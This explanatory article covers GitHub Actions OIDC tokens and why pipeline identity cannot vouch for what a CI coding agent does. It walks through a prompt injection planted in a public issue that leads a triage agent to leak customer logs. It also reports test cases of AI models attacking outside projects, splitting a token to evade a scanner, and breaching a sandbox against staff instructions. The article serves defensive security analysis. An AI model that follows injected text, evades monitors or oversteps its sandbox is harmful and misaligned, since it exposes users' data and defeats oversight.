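# Pipeline identity and agent intent: what CI credentials can and cannot vouch for

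## How a CI job obtains credentials, and why agents were given the same arrangement

Continuous integration (CI) means building and testing software automatically whenever somebody changes its code. Platforms such as GitHub Actions and CircleCI run this work. They often publish the finished software too, which requires credentials, the keys or tokens that give access to a cloud account or package registry. In 2021 GitHub introduced a way for CI jobs to obtain cloud credentials without storing them. The platform signs a short-lived statement identifying the running job, and a cloud service exchanges that statement for a temporary credential. At that time, people generally wrote a job's commands in advance. Some jobs now include a coding agent, a language model that reads material from the project and chooses which commands to run, and the agent can access the job's credentials.

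### Repositories, workflows and jobs

A repository holds the files of a software project and the history of every change to them. Its maintainers are the people who can change those files directly. They work on branches, which are parallel versions of the files, and the main branch usually holds the version in use. Outsiders take part in a public repository mostly through issues and pull requests. An issue is a post with a title and a body, typically a bug report or a request. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes, which the maintainers accept or refuse after review. The example from here on is octo-org/shop, an invented public repository that contains the code of an online shop. A handful of maintainers run it, and anybody with a GitHub account can open an issue.

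Maintainers automate chores with workflows, which are files in the repository that specify which events start which jobs and what the jobs do. An event might be a change to the code, a new pull request, a new issue or a scheduled time. A CI job is one automated run of commands on a temporary machine called a runner. GitHub offers Linux, Windows and macOS runners and gives each workflow run a fresh virtual machine, although organisations can also supply their own machines. Each step of a job runs either a script from the workflow file or an "action", a reusable piece of code that often comes from a third party.

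Automatic issue sorting existed before agents. GitHub's introduction to the platform mentions a workflow that labels every new issue, and a simple script can do that by looking for words such as "refund" or "crash".

### What stored keys cost

Suppose octo-org/shop has a job that uploads the shop's website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) after every change to the main branch. The job has to show that it is authorized to upload. Under the older method, a maintainer creates a key in AWS and saves a copy in GitHub's encrypted secrets store, and the job presents that copy each time it runs. Anyone who has the key can usually use it from any machine until somebody revokes it.

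According to CircleCI (2023), an intruder used malware on an engineer's laptop to steal a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. On December 22, 2022, the intruder copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys out of the company's systems. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also extracted the encryption keys from a running process. On January 4, thirteen days after the copying, the company told all customers to replace their secrets. When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to other systems, and the company admitted it could not tell whether anyone had used customers' keys that way. Its first recommendation to customers was to replace stored credentials with identity tokens wherever they could.

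Keys can also leak from inside a job. In March 2025 somebody compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a popular third-party action that lists the files a change has touched, and jobs that ran the altered version exposed their secrets. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an alert, *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), which names access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys among the exposed material. Like CircleCI, CISA advised users to find every exposed secret and replace it at once.

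Many teams don't replace leaked keys. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, by the security company GitGuardian, reports that 64% of the working secrets it found in public GitHub commits in 2022 still worked four years later. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and its sample covers leaked secrets of every kind, not just those from CI. Still, its explanation is plausible: people put off replacing a key because doing so can break whatever depends on it.

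### The token exchange, step by step

GitHub (2021) announced its alternative that October. It uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. Many "sign in with" buttons on websites use OIDC to identify a person, while GitHub's alternative uses it to identify a CI job.

A maintainer of octo-org/shop has to configure both AWS and GitHub. In AWS, she creates a role, which is a named set of permissions, and allows it to write to the storage that holds the website. She also attaches a trust policy, which AWS uses to decide which jobs may use the role. In the workflow file, she adds the line `id-token: write` to the upload job's permissions. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that this line lets the job request an identity token but gives it no write access to anything else.

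When the job runs, one of its steps requests the token from GitHub, using a web address and a temporary password held in the runner's environment variables, where programs on the machine can read them. GitHub returns an OIDC token, a short, digitally signed statement about the job. Its fields, called claims, include the repository and the branch. The job can choose the claim that names the intended recipient, but GitHub fills in the facts about the run, and the job cannot change them without invalidating the signature. The token is short-lived; the sample in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* expires 300 seconds after it is issued.

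The job then sends the token to AWS. AWS checks the signature against GitHub's public keys, checks that the token has not expired, and compares the claims with the trust policy. In the setup that GitHub recommends for AWS, the policy requires the right recipient and a "subject" that names one repository and one branch, here the main branch of octo-org/shop. The comparison is necessary because the signature proves only that GitHub issued the token, and GitHub also issues tokens to strangers' repositories. GitHub's documentation therefore requires at least one condition. Since February 2026, AWS has also let customers set conditions on selected claims that are specific to GitHub.

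If everything matches, AWS returns a temporary credential for the role and the job uploads the website. GitHub describes the credential as valid only for that job. The role determines what the job can do with the credential, since the token contains no list of permitted actions.

Once agents are involved, it matters that the permission to request a token belongs to the whole job. Code in any step can use it, including code in a third-party action. If the altered changed-files action had run inside the upload job, it could have requested a token too, and AWS would have had no reason, based on the claims, to refuse it.

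The exchange is nonetheless a large improvement on stored keys. GitHub no longer stores a cloud key that an intruder could copy or that someone must remember to replace. The team that runs the cloud account decides in one place what each job may access. A stolen token expires within minutes. A thief could exchange it for a cloud credential in that time, but that credential also expires, whereas the keys in GitGuardian's sample kept working for years.

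Each job also receives a credential for GitHub itself, called the GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub creates it when the job starts, and the job can use it to read the repository or post comments, depending on the permissions in the workflow file. The token is limited to the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes, which on GitHub's own runners means after six hours at most. A job in octo-org/shop would use the GITHUB_TOKEN to label an issue and the AWS credential to open cloud storage.

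### Coding agents inside CI jobs

A coding agent is a language model that reads repository content and acts through tools, such as a shell for running commands or the GitHub interface for posting and editing. In a CI job, it can take over chores that need some reading comprehension. To triage a new issue, it reads the text, decides whether the issue is a bug report or a question, looks for duplicates and applies labels. It can also review pull requests by reading the proposed changes and commenting on mistakes.

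Maintainers can add an agent to a workflow much as they would add any other step. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists ready-made actions for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It also reproduces a simplified version of a labelling workflow from OpenAI's public Codex repository. When someone opens an issue, one job gives Codex a short instruction to choose labels, followed by the issue's title and body. A second job takes the labels from Codex's answer and applies them with an ordinary command. The workflow's settings allow any GitHub user to trigger it.

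GitHub has since built a product around the idea. Its Agentic Workflows appeared as a technical preview early in 2026, advertised as a way for maintainers to arrive in the morning and find issues sorted and failed tests investigated. Maintainers describe the task in plain language, and the product turns the description into a standard workflow file. GitHub said it built the product on Actions, its CI system, because Actions was already central to repository automation on its platform and so "a natural place to start" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). When the product reached public preview in June, GitHub (2026) presented this shared foundation as an advantage, because agentic workflows run as ordinary Actions workflows and an organisation's existing runner groups and policies therefore apply to them.

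Wang and colleagues observe that an agent running in a CI job may inherit the job's file access, token permissions and credentials for outside services. Nobody has to invent a new kind of identity for the agent, because the job already has one.

This arrangement looks well suited to agents. Security teams worry about an agent that runs for months on somebody's laptop with that person's passwords in reach. An agent on a GitHub-hosted runner starts on a clean machine that exists only for that run. It needs no permanent cloud key, so it can't accidentally print one into a public log. Its cloud credential expires, and the credential's role can be limited to one folder of one storage account. Cloud providers already accept the tokens, and a company that has been moving its deployment jobs away from stored keys can set up agents the same way with a few lines of configuration.

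### The triage agent in octo-org/shop

The maintainers of octo-org/shop write a workflow that starts a job whenever somebody opens an issue. The job runs a coding agent with a standing instruction to read the issue, find out whether the problem is already known, add a label and leave a short reply. This is the agent's assigned task, meaning what the maintainers want it to do.

Many of the issues report crashes, and the shop keeps its error logs in AWS, so the maintainers add `id-token: write` to the job and create a role that can only read those logs. The trust policy accepts tokens from the main branch of octo-org/shop, where GitHub runs jobs triggered by new issues. The logs contain some customers' email addresses, because the shop's software records who was logged in when an error occurred. This setup is careful by the usual standards of CI security, since the role cannot change anything,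 the job has no stored cloud key, and no outsider can edit the workflow file.

But an outsider can write the issue that the agent has to read. Suppose a stranger reports a crash at checkout and ends by asking the assistant handling the report to look up yesterday's errors and paste them below in full, so that others can compare. A language model receives the maintainers' instruction and the stranger's paragraph as text in the same input, and it may act on both. This technique is called prompt injection. Somebody places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

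Prompt injection is related to script injection, a long-known problem in CI security in which an attacker writes an issue title that a careless script executes as a command. Script injection requires text that is valid code in the right place. Prompt injection, as Wang and colleagues stress, works through meaning, so a polite English sentence may be enough. An attacker using it needs no access to the workflow file or the maintainers' accounts.

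If the agent complies, it requests and receives a genuine token. AWS checks the signature and the claims, confirms that the job is running on the main branch of octo-org/shop, and issues the credential for reading the logs, just as it would for a legitimate crash report. The token identifies the job making the request, but whether it shows anything about what the job will do is a separate question.

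## What the token's claims establish, and the assumption they leave unproved

When AWS gave the triage job a credential for reading the error logs, every claim in the job's token was true. GitHub hosts the repository, registers the event, reads the workflow file and starts the job, so it can sign claims about these things truthfully. GitHub's reference lists about thirty claims. Some are technical, such as the expiry time, and the others describe where the job runs, which code it runs, what started it, whose account started it and which run it belongs to. Since 2026 a token can also contain labels that an organisation has given its repositories.

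### What GitHub knows when it signs

The claims about place include `repository`, which holds the owner and name (here octo-org/shop), and `ref`, the branch or tag that triggered the run. GitHub stores the repository, so it needs no outside evidence for either claim. If the workflow file assigns the job to an environment, which is a named target such as "production", the token also contains `environment`. Maintainers can attach rules to an environment, such as requiring a particular person to approve each job before it starts. The `runner_environment` claim shows whether the job runs on one of GitHub's machines or on one that the organisation supplies. GitHub knows which it is, but it can't observe what else is running on the organisation's machine.

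The `workflow_ref` claim gives the path and branch of the workflow file, and `workflow_sha` identifies the commit, the saved state of the repository from which GitHub took the file. Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so changing one character of the file produces a different identifier. Organisations can also write a reusable workflow, a file that workflows in many repositories call, which `job_workflow_ref` and `job_workflow_sha` identify. GitHub reads all these files to start the job, so it knows which versions it used. It added most of these claims in January 2023, saying they would help cloud services ["uniquely verify the source of a workflow job"].

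But a workflow file can call code stored elsewhere, and no claim in the reference records which version of a third-party action ran. Suppose octo-org/shop had used tj-actions/changed-files under a version label in March 2025. The altered action could have run with the same `workflow_sha` as the day before, because the workflow file had not changed.

The trigger appears in `event_name`, with values such as `push` for new commits and `issues` for activity on an issue. GitHub generates these events, so it can identify which one started the run. But the documented claims don't distinguish between the twenty kinds of activity that GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists under `issues`, such as opening, labelling or pinning an issue.

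Two more claims, `actor` and `actor_id`, identify the account that initiated the run, which GitHub knows because the person was logged in. That person may not have written the text the agent will read. For example, if a maintainer labels a stranger's issue and the label starts a workflow, the maintainer is the actor, but the stranger wrote the issue. No documented claim identifies an issue's author.

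GitHub assigns each run's identifiers, such as `run_id` and `run_attempt`. A run can contain several jobs, and until November 2025 the token had no claim that identified the exact job. GitHub (2025) then added `check_run_id`, mainly for auditing. An investigator who finds a strange request in a company's records can trace it to one job if the service that received the token kept the claim.

Organization label names begin with `repo_property_`. An administrator defines a property, such as `data_classification`, and gives each repository a value. GitHub can confirm only that somebody set the value. If an administrator classified octo-org/shop as low-risk before the triage job gained access to customer logs, GitHub will keep signing "low-risk" until an administrator changes the value.

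GitHub has all of this information before the job runs its first command. Even if the agent requests the token after reading the issue, the token's claims will be the same except for its timestamps and serial number, whether the issue contains an honest crash report or an instruction to publish the logs.

### Two tokens from octo-org/shop

Suppose the triage workflow runs whenever somebody opens an issue. The maintainers also have it run after every push to the main branch, so that they can test a change to the workflow at once. One afternoon the maintainer mira-dev pushes a small correction. Ten minutes later quietfox88, whom nobody on the team knows, opens the crash report with the request for yesterday's logs. Each event starts a job that requests a token for AWS.

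The first token names main because the push happened on that branch. An issue doesn't belong to a branch, so GitHub has to choose one. According to its list of events, a job that an issue triggers runs at the last commit on the default branch, and only if the workflow file exists on that branch. In octo-org/shop the default branch is main. This rule is sensible because it prevents a stranger from supplying his own version of the workflow.

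It also determines the subject, the claim that most trust policies test. By default GitHub builds the subject from the repository and the branch. It uses the environment instead of the branch if the job has one, and the words `pull_request` if a pull request started the run, but neither applies here. The decoded tokens therefore contain these values:

| Claim | After the maintainer's push | After the stranger's issue |
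|---|---|---|
| `aud` | `sts.amazonaws.com` | `sts.amazonaws.com` |
| `sub` | `repo:octo-org/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` | `repo:octo-org/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` |
| `repository` | `octo-org/shop` | `octo-org/shop` |
| `ref` | `refs/heads/main` | `refs/heads/main` |
| `workflow_ref` | `octo-org/shop/.github/workflows/triage.yml@refs/heads/main` | `octo-org/shop/.github/workflows/triage.yml@refs/heads/main` |
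| `workflow_sha` | `4be17c…` | `4be17c…` |
| `event_name` | `push` | `issues` |
| `actor` | `mira-dev` | `quietfox88` |
| `run_id` | `70418` | `70419` |

Even the commit is the same, since nobody changed main in those ten minutes. A trust policy that tests the audience and the subject, as the log-reading role's does, cannot distinguish the two jobs.

When a stranger opens a pull request, a workflow that listens for the `pull_request` event runs on a temporary branch where GitHub has merged the proposed changes, and the token's subject ends in `pull_request`. A policy that accepts only main refuses that token. The default subject therefore separates code that the maintainers have accepted from code that somebody has only proposed. It doesn't separate text in the same way, because jobs triggered by comments and discussion posts also start on the default branch. So do jobs triggered by forking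 the repository (making one's own copy of it), which anybody can do to a public project. This design was reasonable when the commands in a workflow determined what a job did and a stranger's words were just data for it to process.

A second consequence is that the triage job's agent can overwrite the shop's website, which the maintainers of octo-org/shop would probably not expect. They meant the job to have only the log-reading role, with read-only access. But the trust policy of the role that uploads the website accepts the same subject, so the job can obtain that role too. The agent would have to request the role by name, but the name is in the upload workflow, which anyone can read in a public repository. The maintainers could prevent this by assigning the upload job to its own environment and requiring that environment in the upload role's policy.

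### Which of the differences a trust policy can test

The two tokens differ in their `event_name` and `actor` claims, so a cloud service could in principle treat them differently. Whether a customer can write a trust policy that checks those claims depends on the cloud.

AWS trust policies used to be able to test little beyond a token's audience and subject. Since the February 2026 change, AWS's user guide lists ten GitHub claims that a policy can test individually, including `actor`, the numeric account and repository identifiers, `ref`, `environment` and the workflow name. The list omits the trigger, `workflow_ref` and `workflow_sha`. AWS can test the trigger in GitLab tokens, where the claim is called `pipeline_source`, so its absence for GitHub is probably not due to a technical limit. AWS also uses these GitHub claims only when the job exchanges its token for AWS credentials. If the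 job later requests a log file, the access rules for that file can still refer to the subject but not the actor.

Google Cloud is the most flexible of the three. Its *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* explains that a customer can use any claim in the GitHub token and write conditions as logical expressions. For example, one line can require that the organisation is octo-org, the branch is main and the event is a push.

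Azure is the strictest. In the ordinary setup, the customer chooses an environment, a branch, a tag or pull requests in general, and the token's subject must match that choice exactly. A newer feature, still in preview, allows wildcards and a few more claims. Entra Diff's *Flexible federated identity credentials (preview)* (2026), a record of changes to the documentation for Azure's identity service, shows that as of August the feature could check the subject, the reusable workflow, and the numeric identifiers of the repository and its owner, but not the actor or the event.

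| Can a policy test this claim directly? | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repository_id` | yes | yes | in preview |
| `job_workflow_ref` | yes | yes | in preview |
| `workflow_sha` | no | yes | no |
| `event_name` | no | yes | no |
| `actor` | yes | yes | no |

GitHub lets administrators change what goes into the subject, so a "no" in this table can sometimes become a "yes". Terrateam, a vendor of deployment tools, documents a setup that adds the event name to the subject, so that AWS checks the event when it checks the subject. The new format replaces the old one in every token from that repository, and any trust policy still written for the old format will reject the job. GitHub advises customers to prepare the cloud side before changing the format.

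So octo-org/shop could refuse AWS credentials to every job that an issue starts. This would protect the logs from the attack in the example, but it would also disable the feature the maintainers wanted, since honest crash reports arrive as issues too. A more selective policy would check the actor against a list of the maintainers' account numbers. The agent could then look up logs for the maintainers' issues and would handle everyone else's without them. This would be a real improvement, but it restricts who can start the job rather than what the agent reads. If a maintainer's push starts a run in which the agent goes through all open issues, the token lists the maintainer as the actor, but the agent still reads the stranger's paragraph.

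### The argument behind a trust policy

People who write trust policies rely on an argument that they seldom write down. For the triage job it would go like this:

1. This job runs this workflow at this commit.
2. People whom the organisation trusts reviewed that workflow.
3. Reviewed code does only what its reviewers accepted.

Therefore AWS may issue the credential.

The token is strong evidence for the first premise, provided AWS trusts GitHub's signing key and records, as it must with any identity provider. This evidence covers the workflow file but not the third-party code that the file calls. The weak point is usually the policy. A policy that checks only the default subject establishes that some workflow on the main branch is running, although the token could show more. This is how the triage job could assume the upload role.

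The evidence for the premise about review comes from outside the token. Maintainers can, for instance, require another person to approve every pull request before its changes reach main. If octo-org/shop has such a rule and the trust policy accepts only main, AWS's customer can infer that at least two people agreed to the workflow file. The inference requires both conditions. The example in Microsoft's documentation for the preview feature uses a wildcard to accept any branch of a repository. Under a policy like that, a developer with write access could create a branch, add a workflow that none of her colleagues has seen, and receive the credential. AWS can check whether a branch is protected when the token comes from GitLab, but its list of GitHub conditions has no equivalent. Even a protected branch shows only that somebody approved the changes, which people sometimes do without reading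 them.

The evidence for the remaining premise, about behaviour, has always come from reviewers reading the code, not from the token or the branch rules. The upload job's workflow, for example, builds the website, requests a credential and copies the files into storage. A reviewer can read these three steps and say fairly confidently what will happen, because the machine will execute the commands she has read. CI security has treated exceptions, such as script injection or a third-party action that somebody alters after the review, as defects to fix one at a time, for example by tying an action to an exact commit. Reading the code was a good enough guide to its behaviour that companies could sensibly issue credentials on that basis.

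The triage workflow file contains only a standing instruction in English and a list of tools. The language model writes the commands during the run, after it has seen the issue, so the reviewers' approval of the instruction can't cover those commands.

In the exchange with AWS, checking the signature and reading the claims is authentication, which means confirming who is making the request. The trust policy and the role's permissions handle authorization, which means deciding what that party may do. The premise about behaviour would require an attestation of behaviour, which is trustworthy evidence that a program does, or did, only certain things. GitHub's documentation accurately describes the token only as "proof of the workflow's identity". A successful exchange is therefore not evidence that the agent is doing its assigned task.

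Authorization can limit harm without evidence of what an agent intends. The log-reading role can't delete anything, whatever the agent is trying to do, and a well-chosen role limits the damage from bad code and misled agents alike. That's a good reason to keep roles small, but it helps less when the harm lies within the permissions. The triage agent may read the logs and post replies, and it can publish customers' email addresses by using those two permissions in turn. AWS would allow the read and GitHub would allow the comment, because the job is authorized to do both.

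### What changed in 2026

GitHub made two changes to its token claims in 2026, and both let the claims identify a job's repository more precisely.

An older problem was that, until this year, the default subject identified a repository only by its owner's name and the repository name. If octo-org had renamed itself and left its old AWS roles in place, someone else could have registered the old name, created a repository called shop, and run a job on its main branch. That job's token would have had a genuine signature and the subject `repo:octo-org/shop:ref:refs/heads/main`, so AWS would have issued the credential. For this reason, the OpenID Connect standard forbids reassigning a subject.

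GitHub addresses this by adding permanent numbers to the names. A repository created after July 15, 2026 has a subject such as `repo:octo-org@123456/shop@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`, and a new owner of the old name would get different numbers. Repositories renamed or transferred after that date also switch to the new format. All others, including octo-org/shop, keep the old format until their administrators opt in, so many existing trust policies still depend on names alone. The change doesn't cover GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted edition.

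AWS also recommends numeric identifiers over names in its user guide. According to Entra Diff, Microsoft has required since August that any policy using the preview feature for GitHub check the numeric ID of the repository or its owner, in addition to the subject.

These changes fix a real weakness in the premise about what is running, by ensuring that "octo-org/shop" means the repository the maintainers had in mind. They don't address the attack by quietfox88, in which the repository was never in doubt. If the maintainers opted in, the push and the issue would share the new subject, just as they shared the old one.

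The other change, announced in March in GitHub's *Actions OIDC tokens now support repository custom properties* (2026), introduced the organization labels. Administrators can now include properties of their choice in the tokens of every repository that has a value for them. A company could allow all repositories labelled as its payments team's to use a certain database, and a new repository would get access as soon as somebody labelled it. GitHub names AWS and Azure among the clouds where this works. But neither lists the labels among the GitHub claims it can test directly, so customers there have to include them in the subject. Google Cloud can test them as they are.

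This is useful for a large organisation because one set of labels replaces many hand-written lists of repositories. But the labels describe the repository, so they add nothing about what a particular run does. For example, an administrator could define a true-or-false property named `uses_agents` and set it to true for octo-org/shop. Every token from the repository would then contain it, including those of the website upload, which involves no agent. It would be true both in the token that followed mira-dev's push and in the one that followed the stranger's issue. Newer proposals would put the agent and its task into separate claims.

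## Why a language model in the job breaks the link between identity and behaviour

The premise that reviewed code does only what its reviewers accepted holds up well for the job that uploads the octo-org/shop website. That job builds and copies the website's files in the same way whatever text they contain, so a reviewer's conclusion covers every future run, including runs on files that nobody has written yet. The conclusion must cover those runs because AWS will keep issuing credentials to the job long after the review.

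The triage job's behaviour depends on more than its workflow file. One can write it as a function of four things:

*behaviour = f(w, m, x, s)*

Here *w* is the workflow, including the agent's standing instruction and its tools, *m* is the version of the language model, *x* is all the text the model reads during the run, and *s* is the outcome of sampling. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually samples, meaning it picks a piece at random, weighted by those probabilities.

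If *A* is the set of behaviours that the reviewers accepted, the premise requires *f(w, m, x, s)* to lie in *A* for every possible model version, text and random draw. The reviewers can't establish that by reading *w*. The maintainers could test the agent on a hundred old issues, which is worth doing, but an attacker can write an issue unlike any of them.

| What the behaviour depends on | Who or what settles it | Claim in the GitHub token |
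|---|---|---|
| Workflow (*w*) | The maintainers, when they merge the file | `workflow_sha` |
| Model version (*m*) | The workflow file, a default setting or the model's provider | none |
| Text read (*x*) | Anyone whose writing reaches the agent | none |
| Sampling (*s*) | Chance, during the run | none |

The model version can change while the workflow file stays the same. The model is an optional setting in OpenAI's ready-made action for Codex, part of which Wang and colleagues reproduce, so a maintainer can leave it blank and accept the default.

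The triage agent also reads text beyond the issue that started the job. An agent works in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result as text before it chooses the next. When the triage agent searches for duplicates, it reads issues by other strangers, and when it opens the error logs, it reads whatever the shop's software recorded, which may include something a customer typed into a form. So *x* grows during the run, and part of it depends on what the agent has already done.

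Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, attribute much of the gap between identity and behaviour to sampling. They argue that because the same model can give different answers to the same input, a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. They say the identity of a running program, a category that includes pipeline identity, "authenticates the container and not the content". Their conclusion is right, but randomness is the smaller part of the reason. Even if the provider removed it, so that the same issue always led to the same actions, a reviewer couldn't predict those actions for an issue that a stranger will write next month.

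### Two runs that differ only in the issue

Suppose quietfox88 opens two issues on the same afternoon, and nobody changes the main branch in between. One reports that checkout crashes when a customer enters a discount code. The other repeats that report word for word and adds the paragraph that asks for yesterday's errors in full. GitHub starts the triage job for each issue, and both tokens contain the same workflow, commit, event and actor.

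For the plain report, the agent obtains the log-reading credential, finds the error in yesterday's log, labels the issue as a bug and replies with a link to an older report of the same crash. For the longer one, it obtains the same credential, opens the same log and pastes the contents into its reply, including customers' email addresses. AWS may well record the same requests for both runs, because they differ only afterwards, when the agent comments on GitHub.

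The leak isn't certain, since the model might ignore the extra paragraph, or follow it on one attempt and not on the next.

### Whose intent, and who could attest it

It would help if somebody could attest to the agent's intent before AWS issues the credential. This is difficult partly because "intent" can mean three different things in the run with the longer issue.

Intent can mean the assigned task, which is to sort the issue and reply briefly. The maintainers can attest to this because they wrote it, and GitHub can already confirm which version of the file contains it. But the harmless run had the same assigned task, so attesting to the task doesn't distinguish the two runs.

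It can also mean the action the stranger's text requests, which is publishing the logs. GitHub stores the issue and records which account posted it, so it could sign a record of both, but not a statement that the paragraph is an attack. "Please look at yesterday's errors" is a reasonable thing to write to a triage agent, and nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether the model will treat it as background or as an order.

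The owner of the AWS account would want to know the agent intent, which is the plan the model has formed when it asks for the credential. The plan may match the assigned task or the stranger's request, or combine them, for example by pasting the logs with the email addresses removed. No outside party observes the plan directly, but one could ask the model about it or read its chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they act.

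An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggests that a model's answers about its task don't reliably predict what it will do. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the point just before the model submitted the code. They took its summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test, and separately let it continue the task in a simulation. With about four pieces added, the model answered more often than not that the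 attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 added, it still went ahead with the attack in every simulated sample.

A blunter addition to the summary, a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, worked better, and the model continued in only 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. These were also hacking tasks with safeguards switched off, so the size of the gap may not carry over to an agent that sorts issues. It is still a poor sign for any scheme that issues credentials based on an agent's stated purpose.

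Reading a model's chain of thought can help a monitor catch some bad plans, but the absence of a warning there doesn't show that a plan is good. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a scanner detected a login token and stopped the model, it split the token in two and rejoined the pieces at run time. Its reasoning openly stated that the purpose was to evade the scanner. In the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, however, the models considered possible harm in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

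Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent as one of five gaps that no current technology or regulation resolves, and they doubt that engineering alone will close them. The evidence so far supports their doubt when the intent to be verified is the model's own plan.

### Older problems that look similar

Security engineers will recognise the attack by quietfox88 as a relative of the "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

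The triage job is a confused deputy because a stranger who can't read the logs can get the job to read them for him. Hardy's remedy was to make the user supply a permission with the file name, so that the compiler would use the user's permission to write the user's output and its own permission to write its statistics. This works because the compiler's code handles the two permissions separately. In the triage job, the maintainers' instruction and the stranger's text arrive in one input, and a legitimate crash lookup serves both parties at once. The stranger can also propose any action the agent's tools allow, while the compiler's user could choose only a file name.

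Maintainers can reliably fix script injection, but the same fix does not stop prompt injection. A script is vulnerable to script injection when it pastes an issue's title straight into a shell command, because a quotation mark in the right place ends the quoted text and the shell runs what follows. Maintainers can prevent this by passing the title as an environment variable, whose contents the shell treats as plain characters if the script quotes it properly. The Codex labelling workflow that Wang and colleagues reproduce already passes the model's answer to its labelling script as a variable. A stranger can still write an issue that persuades the model to choose the wrong labels, and the script will apply them. Text can therefore influence what a job does even when the agent has no tools and only returns an answer.

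A malicious dependency is outside code that a job downloads and runs, such as the altered changed-files action of March 2025. It changes the program, *w* in the function above, and pinning the workflow to exact commits guards against it. When quietfox88 attacks, every file is the one the maintainers approved, so pinning doesn't keep the agent from reading the paragraph about yesterday's errors.

### Whether anything here is new

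An experienced CI engineer might reply that the premise that jobs run reviewed code was never strictly true. Projects routinely run their tests on a stranger's pull request before anyone has read it. Installing one package often brings in dozens of others, and hardly any team reads them all. Teams handle this by giving such jobs roles with few permissions, or no credentials. On this view, an agent is one more piece of unreviewed code, and the existing rules cover it.

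As a rule of thumb, the maintainers of octo-org/shop can assume that anyone who writes text for the agent could also write its commands. They wouldn't let a stranger's script both read customer logs and post on a public page, so they shouldn't let a triage agent do both either.

An attacker needs much less to attack through the triage agent than through a dependency or a pull request. An attack through a dependency requires taking over a project or publishing a package that others will install. An attack through a pull request requires working code, which runs in a job whose default token subject already distinguishes it from accepted code. An attack through the triage agent requires only a paragraph of ordinary English, submitted in a form that the project invites everyone to use, and the job runs with the main branch's token subject.

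A language model also has no equivalent of the environment variable. A shell's parser (the part that splits a command into its pieces) applies fixed rules about which characters are instructions and which are data, but a language model has no such parser. Maintainers can put the stranger's text between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as data, which may make an attack less likely to succeed. But whether the model follows that instruction also depends on the text between the markers.

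The last difference is that the triage agent's purpose is to read what strangers write. A project can freeze a dependency or run a pull request's tests without credentials, and the job still does its work. A triage agent that ignored strangers' issues would have little to do. It also couldn't ignore every request in an issue, because the maintainers of octo-org/shop want it to act on requests like "this happened yesterday at three, could you check the logs?"

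As the engineer says, the premise was always an approximation. Maintainers could make it more accurate for ordinary jobs by reviewing more code and pinning more versions, but further review of the triage job's workflow does not restrict the text the job receives.

### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can also depart from its assigned task without prompt injection. In July 2026 OpenAI described testing an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox was meant to block access to the open internet, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then opened the pull request.

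The instruction about GitHub was honest guidance for contributors, not something planted, and it happened to conflict with what the staff wanted. Earlier models with the same instructions had given up at the same obstacle, so using a more capable model made the outcome worse.

OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It also warned that a replay may not reproduce the original action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. A replay without misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a script.

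OpenAI's account gives cases but no rates. In September, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) published rates for a much harsher setting in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into simulated hacking exercises with a list of the network addresses it was allowed to attack. The open internet wasn't on the list but appeared to be reachable, and the instructions didn't suggest attacking anything there. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

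AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour. Most runs began with a summary in which every earlier attempt at the exercise had failed. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes gave that as a reason for going ahead, so the behaviour could be less common against real targets. But its reasons for suspicion weren't always sound. In one case it called a 64-character code fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63.

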